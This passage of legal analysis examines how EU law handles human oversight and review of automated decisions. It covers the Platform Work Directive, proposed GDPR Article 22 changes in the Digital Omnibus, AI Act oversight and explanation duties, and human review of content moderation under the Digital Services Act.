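Article 10(2) of the directive also protects the people who oversee automated systems from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing their job, which includes overriding decisions. Article 11 requires the contact person to have authority but does not repeat this protection. A platform that wanted to dismiss an employee for reinstating too many drivers might therefore argue that she answered review requests and was not an overseer. Because the directive sets only minimum standards, national legislatures could prevent this by expressly protecting both groups.

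Article 11 excludes self-employed workers who are also "business users" under the EU's 2019 regulation on relations between online platforms and the businesses that sell through them. That regulation has its own rules on suspensions and complaints.

### Most member states missed the deadline

Most member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for turning the directive into national law. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws. About half of the other 24 were debating legislation, and France was still drafting its own. After the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that four countries had complied. Haász (2026) gives the same figure in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, an article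 for the Hungarian news site 444. The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, because 444 tags it in the article along with the other three.

Germany is among the countries that are late. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had called on the federal government to present a draft bill before the deadline. Stawiska also reports that trade unions have warned that some governments plan to weaken existing labour law. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) quotes the European Commission urging member states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which may impose fines.

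If a platform's app suspends a courier's account in Berlin in December 2026, the delay means that she normally cannot rely on Article 10(5) against the platform, because it is a private company. German courts must interpret existing German law in line with the directive as far as they can, and in some circumstances she could claim damages from the state for failing to act on time, but neither is a quick way to get her account back. She still has her rights under the GDPR, but Article 22 helps her only if the suspension was solely automated.

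### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

Before most member states had acted on the directive, the Commission proposed to make automated decisions easier to justify under the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws presented on 19 November 2025, included a new version of Article 22. This version would have kept the three exceptions but widened the one for contracts, which depends on the meaning of "necessary".

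If "necessary" is read strictly, a bank that could ask an employee to assess loan applications does not need to automate them. The 2018 guidelines come close to this reading. Under them, the controller should show that no other effective and less intrusive means would achieve the same goal, although the number of cases can make human assessment impractical. For example, an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to produce a shortlist. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice read the same word strictly in Article 6, the GDPR's general rule on when processing is lawful. The processing had to be "objectively indispensable" for a purpose integral to the contract. If that standard also governs Article 22, few banks could meet it for an ordinary loan, because banks made such loans long before they had software.

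The Commission's version would have resolved this doubt in favour of companies by allowing an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. According to the accompanying recital 38, an explanatory paragraph in the preamble, the possibility of a human decision "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing" (Council of the EU, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026). If several equally effective automated solutions existed, the company should choose the less intrusive one, but it would not have to compare them with a decision made by a person.

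The proposal also replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from the general ban. That seems only partly right, because a list of permitted cases still implies a ban on all others. But courts tend to interpret exceptions to an individual's right narrowly, and they might have interpreted a list of permissions more broadly. The change to "necessary" would probably have had the greater effect.

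There is a reasonable case for the Commission's proposal. A person could in principle make almost any decision that software makes about a customer, so if this possibility alone ruled out automation, the contract exception would cover hardly anything, which is presumably not what the legislature intended. Customers may also prefer an immediate answer to one that takes days, and those who dislike the answer could still ask for a person to reconsider it. A strict rule can also backfire, because a bank that cannot use the exception has a reason to hire an employee to approve the software's refusals without properly reviewing them. An openly automated decision with a serious appeal may protect applicants better than a nominal human decision without one.

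Opponents doubt that the appeal would be serious. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights organisations, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. The gaps in Article 22(3) make this a strong objection. If more decisions are automated, more people will depend on a remedy that has no independent reviewer, carries no clear duty to give reasons and helps only those who know about it. Companies would also have less reason to pay for human judgement at the start, because they would need reviewers only for the minority who complain. But the objection is at least as much a reason to improve Article 22(3) as to leave Article 22(2) alone.

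The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, took a milder position on the proposal in their Joint Opinion 2/2026 of February 2026. In their press release, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), they strongly urge the legislature not to adopt another part of the package, a narrower definition of personal data. But they place the changes to automated decisions among those that need "fine-tuning", and say these changes should be clarified to make them "meaningful and legally sound".

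### The Council's smaller change

In the Council, where the national governments negotiate, the compromise text of 20 February 2026 deleted both the new Article 22 and recital 38. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed the deletion and recommended that negotiators reject any attempt to reopen the subject. By April, several governments had asked for the subject to return, and the Presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's work, reinstated an amendment in a reduced form.

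The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, describes a new approach that would keep the Article 22 right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and leave its exceptions unchanged. Only the recital would change, to clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even if it is not the only way to reach the decision. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a revised recital also restated the individual's right. The draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2026), kept the clarification about contracts.

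The clarification would be in a recital, which helps courts to interpret a regulation but cannot override its articles. A court would still have to decide whether automation was necessary for the woman's loan contract. It would know that the mere availability of an employee does not settle the question, but not what does. A bank might cite the volume of applications, the customer's wish for an immediate answer, or the salaries it saves. The June draft does not distinguish between these reasons, although accepting the last would make the exception available to almost any company. The authorities' request for clarification therefore applies to the Council's version too.

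The same package could also affect platform workers who are business users. Under the April note, the 2019 regulation's rules on suspensions and complaints would apply only until the end of 2032. Unless the Platform Work Directive is amended before then, these workers could lose the protection of those rules while remaining excluded from Article 11. However, a wider contract exception in the GDPR would not allow platforms to automate suspensions where national law implements Article 10(5), because Article 10(5) has no such exception.

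The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that final negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments by members of the European Parliament on the GDPR and on the separate rules for electronic communications, according to its *Ranking* (2026). In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of disagreements within its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party.

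In March the heads of state and government called for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026. The part that delayed the AI Act became law separately in the summer, but the GDPR part will almost certainly miss that deadline. Until the institutions agree, the 2016 wording of Article 22 continues to apply, and a bank that automates its refusals under the contract exception has to be ready to defend in court its claim that doing so is "necessary".

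## Human oversight as a design and staffing duty in the AI Act

The AI Act will require people to oversee a bank's scoring system, regardless of what the GDPR allows the bank to automate. This duty applies to the system as a whole rather than to individual refusals, and it begins with the company that builds the software.

### Which systems are high-risk

The Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its intended use is on a list of sensitive fields, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces. These fields include biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services, policing, migration and the courts. Listed uses include assessing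 an individual's creditworthiness and allocating work based on someone's behaviour. The Commission has estimated that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the list. One ground is that the system only looks for departures from earlier decision patterns and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". No authority checks this conclusion beforehand, although the provider must document it and register the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a gap here, because people may rely too heavily on a system that is only meant to support them, and the Act's safeguards against such reliance do not apply if the provider has concluded that the risk is not significant. The gap matters less for the woman who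 was refused a loan, because the exception does not cover systems that profile people, and credit scoring is profiling.

In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying AI systems as high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, they treat human involvement as irrelevant to that classification because it does not change the system's purpose. If an employee really decides the bank's refusals, those refusals may fall outside the GDPR ban, but the bank would still have to arrange for someone to oversee the scoring system.

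### What the provider must build

The current text of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". For example, it is easy to foresee that a bank employee given two hundred refusals to review every morning will approve them unread, so a provider could hardly ignore that possibility.

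Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the software, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it might design a screen that shows an applicant's income records beside the score, and advise banks to limit the number of files each employee handles in an hour.

The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

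- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly, using the tools available;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

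The power to override is close to what the 2018 GDPR guidelines require of a reviewer. Monitoring is a different task. An employee cannot tell from one file that the system has begun to misjudge self-employed applicants, but a colleague who compares a month of results might.

Legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They warn that providers may treat the reference to automation bias as a mere duty to notify, which they could satisfy with a paragraph in the manual. In their view, providers must take measures that make over-reliance less likely, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. That seems the better reading, since a warning that changes nobody's behaviour does little for effective oversight. But a provider could reply that the text only uses the words "remain aware".

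The article does not mention the opposite error, rejecting a sound output. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers may therefore prefer designs that encourage overseers to disagree too often. A bank employee who distrusts every score may refuse applicants whom the system had rightly approved, which would harm both the bank and its customers.

### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

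The word "separately" in Article 14(5) matters because a second person who sees that the first has approved a match may simply follow. However, the two people confirm only who someone is. If a stadium uses the system to enforce a lawful ban on certain visitors, they must agree that the man at the gate is the man in the photograph, but the provision does not require them to decide whether he should be turned away.

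EU or national law can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. The waiver therefore covers many of the settings where a false match would do the most harm. Article 26(10) separately bars the police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely on the output" of a system that identifies people from recorded material. This limit has no such waiver, but its wording resembles GDPR Article 22 and leaves the same doubt about how much a person must contribute to the decision.

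### What the deployer must staff

Article 26(2) of the AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need for it. The GDPR guidelines also include competence and authority, but not support. Support could prove the most useful of the four, since it would naturally cover time to read the system's output, access to records and a manager who accepts disagreement, but the Act does not define it. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, Article 26 does not protect overseers from dismissal for overriding the system.

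Otherwise the deployer may organise its staff as it likes, as long as it carries out the measures the provider has indicated. A bank, for example, could appoint one analyst or a department. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act treats a bank as meeting the monitoring duty if it follows the internal governance rules of financial services law.

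Only the provider has an express duty concerning automation bias, even though the deployer controls some of its causes. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and whether anyone answers for mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26(2) should be read together with Article 14, so that a deployer must also address the causes within its control. Without that reading, a bank could defeat the purpose of a provider's excellent system by imposing a quota on its staff.

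The 2026 amendments left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened the more general duty in Article 4. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. However, Article 26(2) still requires the people a bank assigns to human oversight to have the necessary training.

### Taking part in a decision and being able to correct it

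The GDPR and the AI Act can require different things of the same employee. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) explain the difference by the person's causal role in the decision process. A person is "constitutive" if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and "corrective" if it produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them.

If the bank's refusals wait in a queue until an employee clicks to release them, she is a gate, even if she never reads a file. If the bank instead sends every refusal at noon unless she stops it, she is a switch, because the refusals go out even if she is away. Her screen and her working day may look the same in both cases.

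An overseer can also correct a system at different times. She may watch it live and stop a particular output, or study last week's logs and change the settings for next week. She may also set limits in advance, for example by barring the system from refusing anyone whose income data are incomplete. Studying the logs may protect more people, but only live intervention, or a review before the result takes effect, can help the applicant whose case is being decided.

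Baum and Laux read the wording of Article 22 as requiring a gate, whereas oversight under Article 14 is a corrective role that also requires preparation and real capacity to intervene. They conclude that good oversight may protect people better than an employee who approves everything. This is true, but the comparison slightly understates what the GDPR requires, because the 2018 guidelines and the Amsterdam appeal ruling already treat the involvement of an employee without influence as insufficient. Article 14(5) also fits their distinction awkwardly, because it appears under the heading "Human oversight" but the two people who must confirm a biometric match are plainly gates.

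One person can do both jobs, and at a small lender she may have to. Baum and Laux warn that this creates a conflict, because she would be overseeing a process she helps to run. They suggest having somebody else review the overall pattern of decisions, or designing the system to show her where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

### Whether oversight satisfies GDPR Article 22

If a bank complies fully with the AI Act, it may hope that its refusals no longer count as "solely" automated. The European data protection authorities gave this idea some support in a 2021 joint opinion on the proposed Act. Laux and Ruschemeier report that the authorities said qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the right in Article 22 of the GDPR.

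That view is defensible because a trained overseer with the authority to reverse an output, the tools to understand it and a warning about over-reliance has nearly everything the GDPR guidelines require of a reviewer. It would be odd for the EU to make a bank equip an overseer this way and then treat the resulting decisions as solely automated.

Laux and Ruschemeier take the opposite position, relying on *SCHUFA*, which the Court decided after the joint opinion. On their reading, the test is whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. The AI Act regulates how the provider designs the system and how the deployer staffs it. Even if both do everything the Act requires, the overseer could still follow the score in almost every case.

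Their conclusion is right, but *SCHUFA* is not the best support for it, because the judgment left open whether a capable reviewer who usually agrees with a score has made her own decision. The distinction between a gate and a switch supports the conclusion more simply. An analyst who only checks the scoring system monthly acts as a switch, so she may provide all the oversight that Article 14 requires without taking part in any refusal.

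This is compatible with the joint opinion, which said only that oversight "could" satisfy Article 22. If the overseer examines each file before the decision takes effect, the bank's records under the AI Act would help prove her competence and authority, but the bank would still have to show that she used both. If she oversees the system only in general, the refusal remains solely automated, and the bank needs one of the GDPR's exceptions.

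Complying with the GDPR does not satisfy the AI Act either. An employee who carefully decides every application may know nothing about the system's error rates and have no way to stop it. The amended Act also states that it does not affect the GDPR, apart from specific rules on using sensitive data to correct bias and on testing. A bank therefore cannot excuse a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR by showing that its supplier's software met Article 14 of the AI Act. The bank is normally the controller, and a provider that only supplies the software usually has no say over how the bank processes its customers' data.

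### The right to an explanation

Article 14 does not give the loan applicant a right to request anything from the bank. Article 26(11) requires the bank to tell her that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about her, and Article 86 lets her ask for an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the bank, as deployer, must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

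The right applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a system on the Annex III list, unless the system is used for critical infrastructure. As under the GDPR, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The affected person must also consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The phrase "they consider" makes the person's own view relevant, though a court would probably expect some reason for it.

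Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", which is its main difference from the GDPR. Even if an employee studied the score and made the refusal herself, the applicant can still ask what part the score played. Adding an employee would therefore not free the bank from Article 86, though it may free the bank from GDPR Article 15(1)(h) in some countries. The explanation is also broader in one respect, because the "main elements of the decision" should include the employee's own reasons, whereas the GDPR right concerns the logic of the system.

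In other respects the AI Act right is narrower. It does not cover automated rules too simple to meet the Act's definition of AI, or AI systems that are not high-risk. It gives her no right to have anyone reconsider the refusal, and it sets no deadline for the explanation. It also applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that its practical effect may be limited because the GDPR right overshadows it. That is likely for fully automated refusals, but when people make decisions with a system's help, the GDPR often leaves a gap that Article 86 can fill. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that called for the right, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

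Article 86 may leave a gap when an organisation buys in a score. It covers decisions "taken by the deployer", meaning the organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority. If a credit agency runs the system and sells only the result, the bank may say that it uses a score and not an AI system, while the agency says that it refused nobody. The Wiesbaden court was concerned about the same gap in *SCHUFA*. A court could close it much as in that case, by treating the score as the agency's decision, but Article 86 does not provide for this.

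### When the duties apply

The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, set new dates for Articles 14 and 26. The articles apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III. For AI in products covered by Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028, twelve months later than originally planned.

The oversight duty may also change for some products. The Commission can limit the application of Article 14 where product safety law already gives equivalent or better protection, and must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Machinery has moved to a separate regime, under which the Commission must write comparable requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028.

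Under the preamble to the amending regulation, the exemption for older systems depends on when the provider first put that type and model on the market, not when a particular customer bought it. If a software company sells its first copy in November 2027, a private bank that buys the same model in 2029 could use it without the new duties, provided that the design has not changed significantly. Credit models need regular updates, and it is unclear whether retraining one on new data is a significant design change. Providers have a reason to argue that it is not, since the exemption would then still apply.

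The legislature did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the exemption for older systems covers "this Regulation", not just the postponed chapter. Read literally, it protects the operators of every high-risk system now in service until the system's design changes significantly after the new date, except that public authorities' systems have a 2030 deadline. The applicant would then have a right she could use against hardly anyone. A court might resist that result because it would make the earlier start of Article 86 almost pointless, but the wording favours the bank.

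### The missing standard and the problem of proof

The Act relies on technical standards to turn phrases such as "effectively overseen" into requirements an engineer can follow. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standards for high-risk systems, which are to cover human oversight, were still delayed when the legislature postponed the duties in July 2026.

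Official guidance on oversight is also unfinished. The amended Act sets no date for the Commission's guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, beyond a statement in the preamble that support should be ready "in due time". Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out that the May draft covers only which systems are high-risk, not how to meet the requirements. The consultation on that draft closed on 23 July, and the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

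Even with a standard, a supervisor would find it hard to test whether oversight works. It can check that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course. But awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, and a single mistaken approval does not show that the bias caused the mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that researchers usually establish such a bias through experiments with many decisions, and that re-enacting a company's whole procedure for a court case would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might examine the time stamps on decisions for signs that nobody was paying attention.

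It may also be unclear what the overseer should have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which software selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider promises that the selection rate for any minority group will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The software picks four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer might reasonably see no unfairness in so small a difference. The provider's threshold does not bind her either, since EU discrimination law relies less on fixed percentages and more on context. If she lets the selection stand, a supervisor cannot easily tell whether she exercised judgement or just trusted the software.

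Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the future standard refer to the current state of research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Testing each oversight arrangement with real users would provide better evidence, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will require such costly tests. The remaining evidence is the system's automatic logs, which deployers must keep for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A rejected candidate who learns about the software a year later may find that the employer has deleted the time stamps an expert would need.

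## Human review of content moderation under the Digital Services Act

Content moderation is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not normally cover software that takes down posts. That software is instead covered by the Digital Services Act, which requires human involvement only after someone complains.

Suppose a man films a street protest where a song is playing from a loudspeaker. He posts the video on a large social network with a comment attacking an extremist group whose flag is visible in the crowd. The network's software recognises the flag, classifies the video as terrorist propaganda and removes it within seconds, without any employee having watched it.

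### Detection and removal

The network may have been looking for such videos on its own initiative. Under Article 7 of the Act, a platform that searches for illegal content diligently and in good faith does not lose its exemption from liability for what users post solely because of that search.

Alternatively, another user may have reported the video under Article 16. Such a notice should explain why the content is illegal and where it is, and it usually includes the sender's name and email address. If a diligent company could tell from the notice, without a detailed legal examination, that the video is illegal, the law treats the network as knowing about it. The network may then be liable if it leaves the video up, which gives it a reason to remove the video before reviewing it carefully.

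Under Article 16, the network must decide on notices in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", but a person does not have to make the decision. If software handles the notice, the network only has to tell the sender. The preamble to the Council of the EU's final text mentions removals "exclusively by automated means". Software may handle even notices from trusted flaggers, which are expert organisations given priority status by a Digital Services Coordinator.

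There are good reasons to let software act first. Propaganda does much of its harm in the first hours, and a network can restore a post it removed by mistake. But a protest video restored two weeks later has lost most of its audience.

The EDPB warns in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) that even a rather low error rate can produce a large number of errors on the largest platforms. For example, a 1% error rate across ten million automated decisions in a month would affect 100,000 posts.

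### What the user learns

Under Article 17, the network must send the man a statement of reasons by the time the removal takes effect. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or term of service that the video supposedly broke, and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of automated means to find the video or decide what to do with it.

The duty extends to milder measures, such as cutting a user's advertising revenue or showing a post to fewer people. It therefore covers "shadow banning", in which a platform hides someone's posts without telling them. It does not cover removals that an authority has ordered or deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as spam from fake accounts.

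This disclosure is broader than the GDPR's. A bank has to tell an applicant about automation only where Article 22 applies, whereas the network must mention its software even if a moderator made the final decision. However, Article 17 does not expressly require the network to say whether anybody watched the video. The sentence "we use automated tools to detect and assess content" could describe a removal by software alone or one a moderator made after ten minutes' consideration. The network could hardly defend such a sentence, because the statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". But the man may be unable to tell that it is vague.

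### The complaint

The man then has at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge, and does not have to cite any law. Article 20 gives the same right to people who reported a post that the network left up, so a woman who reported a threat against her can also have the decision reconsidered. The right covers suspended accounts and lost advertising income as well as removed posts.

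If the complaint shows that the video was neither illegal nor against the network's rules, the network must restore it without undue delay. It must give reasons for its decision either way, whereas Article 22(3) of the GDPR does not clearly require a bank to do so. The Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline for responding to the complaint.

If the network rejects the complaint, the man can take it to an independent dispute settlement body that a Digital Services Coordinator has certified. He can also go there without complaining to the network first. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases, and may charge him no more than a nominal fee. If he wins, the network pays the body's fees. The decision does not bind the network, but the people who make it do not work for the company that removed the video. The GDPR does not guarantee a loan applicant this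 independence. He can go to court at any stage.

Article 20 applies only to online platforms, which disseminate content to the public, and generally exempts those with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than EUR 10 million. A small forum or a web-hosting company must give users reasons for removing their content, but the Act does not require it to have a person consider their complaints.

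### Whether each complaint needs a reader

Article 20(6) requires platforms to have "appropriately qualified staff" supervise decisions on complaints, and not to rely on automated means alone. Suppose a platform receives 5,000 complaints in a day. Software compares each post with the rules again and drafts an answer. A team leader checks fifty of the answers, looks at a chart of the results and releases all 5,000.

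The text offers some support for this arrangement. People often supervise work they do not do themselves, as a head nurse supervises a ward without giving every injection. The preamble also calls for complaint-handling systems that are "subject to human review where automated means are used", and a person can review a system by sampling its results.

Under Article 20(6), decisions on complaints must be supervised by qualified staff and not taken "solely on the basis of automated means". The second requirement applies to each decision. If software rejects a user's complaint and nobody reads it, that decision is solely automated, however well staff supervise the software. If checking a sample of decisions were enough, the second requirement would add almost nothing to the first. The platform must also assess whether the complaint contains sufficient grounds, which is hard to do diligently without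 reading it.

The better reading is therefore that a person must consider each complaint before the platform responds, acting as what Baum and Laux call a gate rather than a switch.

A moderator can still decide some complaints in a batch. If 5,000 people complain about the removal of identical copies of one video, a moderator can watch it once and apply the result to all of them, at least where the users' comments do not change its meaning. But if they complain about 5,000 different videos that software has labelled as terrorist propaganda, the videos may have nothing in common except the label, which is what the users dispute.

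The Act does not define "appropriately qualified" either. For the protest video, a moderator would need to understand the language of the comment and know enough about local politics to distinguish criticism of the group from support for it. Very large platforms must report how many moderators they have for each official EU language and their qualifications. A supervisor can therefore at least check whether a network has anyone who reads Maltese to handle complaints in Maltese. Article 20 does not require that the reviewer had no part in the removal.

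### When a platform stops handling complaints

Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Platforms must also stop processing, for a reasonable period, notices and complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. "Manifestly" means that a layperson could see the problem without substantive analysis.

Under this second kind of suspension, the man could lose access to the only human reviewer the Act gives him within the network. The platform must first warn him, explain its reasons and assess his case individually, taking into account factors such as the number of his complaints and, where possible, his intention. The EDPB welcomed these safeguards in its draft because, in its view, they make it possible to avoid automated decisions. That seems optimistic, because Article 23 does not require a person to decide, although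 the safeguards would be difficult to automate well since software is bad at judging intention. The EDPB also considers it likely that such suspensions may significantly affect people's rights, so a platform that left them to software would have to consider Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Copyright and terrorist content

The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive applies to the song from the loudspeaker. Under Article 17, a service that makes money by organising large amounts of users' uploads is liable for works uploaded without permission, unless it meets several conditions. One condition is that it makes its best efforts to keep out specific works that rightholders have identified. Large services do this mostly with software that compares uploads with a database.

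Article 17(9) of that directive requires a complaint procedure for users and says that decisions to remove or block uploads "shall be subject to human review". It does not mention supervision, so a platform would find it harder to justify reviewing only a sample of decisions than under the Digital Services Act. The requirement appears in a sentence about complaints, which suggests that a person must review disputed removals, not every match the software finds. The details depend on national law because this is a directive.

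The Terrorist Content Regulation of 2021 involves a person earlier. It allows a national authority to order the removal of terrorist content within one hour, in which case an official rather than the platform has assessed the content. If an authority finds that a service is exposed to terrorist content, the service must also take its own measures. It may choose these measures and need not use automated tools. If it uses technical tools, it must add safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to avoid removing material that isn't terrorist content.

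The regulation does not expressly require a person to approve each removal, although the word "verification" suggests checking what the software has found, and checking before removal is the obvious way to prevent wrongful removals. Its separate complaint procedure requires the service to answer within two weeks but, surprisingly, does not mention human involvement.

The network's reason for removing the protest video may therefore determine when a person must review it. If an authority has found the network exposed to terrorist content and the network removes the video as such content, it needs human verification as part of its ordinary process. If no authority has made that finding and the network applies its own ban on extremist symbols, human review can wait until the man complains.

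### Removal as an automated decision under the GDPR

Human review at the complaint stage may come too late to satisfy the GDPR. If the first removal is a solely automated decision with significant effects, Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies, even if a moderator later corrects it.

In paragraph 22 of version 1.0 of its guidelines, adopted on 11 September 2025, the EDPB accepted that some removals of allegedly illegal content could significantly affect the user. According to the EDPB, the decision remains solely automated if nobody is involved, if the involvement is not meaningful, or if the moderator "draws strongly" on the software's recommendation.

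The last of these phrases comes from *SCHUFA*, where it described a lender's reliance on another company's score. The EDPB applies it to a moderator and software within the same platform, and treats reliance on the software as a reason to disregard the moderator's involvement.

Taken literally, this is stricter than the 2018 guidelines, which allow a competent reviewer with the power to change the result to agree with the system. As the network improves its software, a careful moderator will follow it more often, and at some point her decisions would count as automated even though she works exactly as before. A better test would be whether she formed her own view of the protest video and could explain it without referring to the software's label.

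### Objections from industry and civil society

The EDPB invited comments until 31 October 2025. The platform industry objected mainly to the idea that removals have serious enough effects to fall under Article 22. DOT Europe (2025), a Brussels association representing internet companies, argued that the draft did not explain why removals would have such effects. It pointed out that the 2018 guidelines reserve Article 22 for "serious impactful effects", such as a refusal of credit or a denial of citizenship. It added that most moderation concerns harmless content and enforces terms that users have consented to by using the service.

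Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, called the EDPB's reading of Article 22 "excessive" and made the argument about effects in almost the same words. It wanted the guidelines to state that voluntary searches for illegal content are unlikely to amount to automated decision-making.

The argument about effects is convincing for most single posts. The man loses one video but can still use the network, which is hardly comparable to losing a loan. The argument is much less convincing when a platform suspends an account from which somebody earns a living. Under the 2018 guidelines, it matters whether a decision significantly affects a person's circumstances or choices, has a prolonged or permanent impact, or leads to exclusion, and a permanent ban can do all three. The EDPB had written only that "some" removals "could" have such effects, so Bitkom was attacking a broader claim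 than the EDPB had made when it complained that the draft appeared to cover most automated enforcement.

The point about consent is weak. Accepting a network's terms by using it is not the explicit consent that Article 22 of the GDPR requires, and agreeing to the rules does not show how seriously a wrong decision affects a person.

The industry group DOT Europe also wrote that the draft's warning about high error rates describes today's tools, and that these will improve. This is a fair criticism of guidelines meant to last for years, although better software would not change who makes the decision.

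In the same consultation, EDRi's *Consultation Response by European Digital Rights for the Draft EDPB Guidelines* (2025) welcomed the warning. EDRi argued that automated moderation "cannot be presumed necessary" when it creates its own risks of error, discrimination and chilling effects on speech. For recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, it also asked for "effective and informed" human oversight. EDRi considers such oversight impossible if the people who operate a system cannot understand its logic.

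That requirement concerns what the moderator needs in order to disagree with the software, so it would help her more than the "draws strongly" test, which concerns how often she agrees. But the requirement may be too strict, because a moderator can recognise that a comment criticises an extremist group without knowing how the software arrived at its label.

### The final guidelines

According to the EDPB's report on the consultation, 18 of the 33 contributions came from companies and business associations and five from non-governmental organisations. The criticisms summarised in the report include concern about applying Article 22 to the automated removal of illegal content.

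The final version, the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), followed on 17 September 2026. According to the report, it recognises content moderation as a substantial public interest. It also treats the Digital Services Act as providing suitable measures to protect users under Article 22(2)(b), the exception for decisions that a law authorises. Version 1.0 already treated the Act this way for removals that follow a notice.

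The protest video may reveal the man's political opinions, which are sensitive data under the GDPR. Without his explicit consent, the network's software could use them for such a decision only if a public interest of this kind is recognised.

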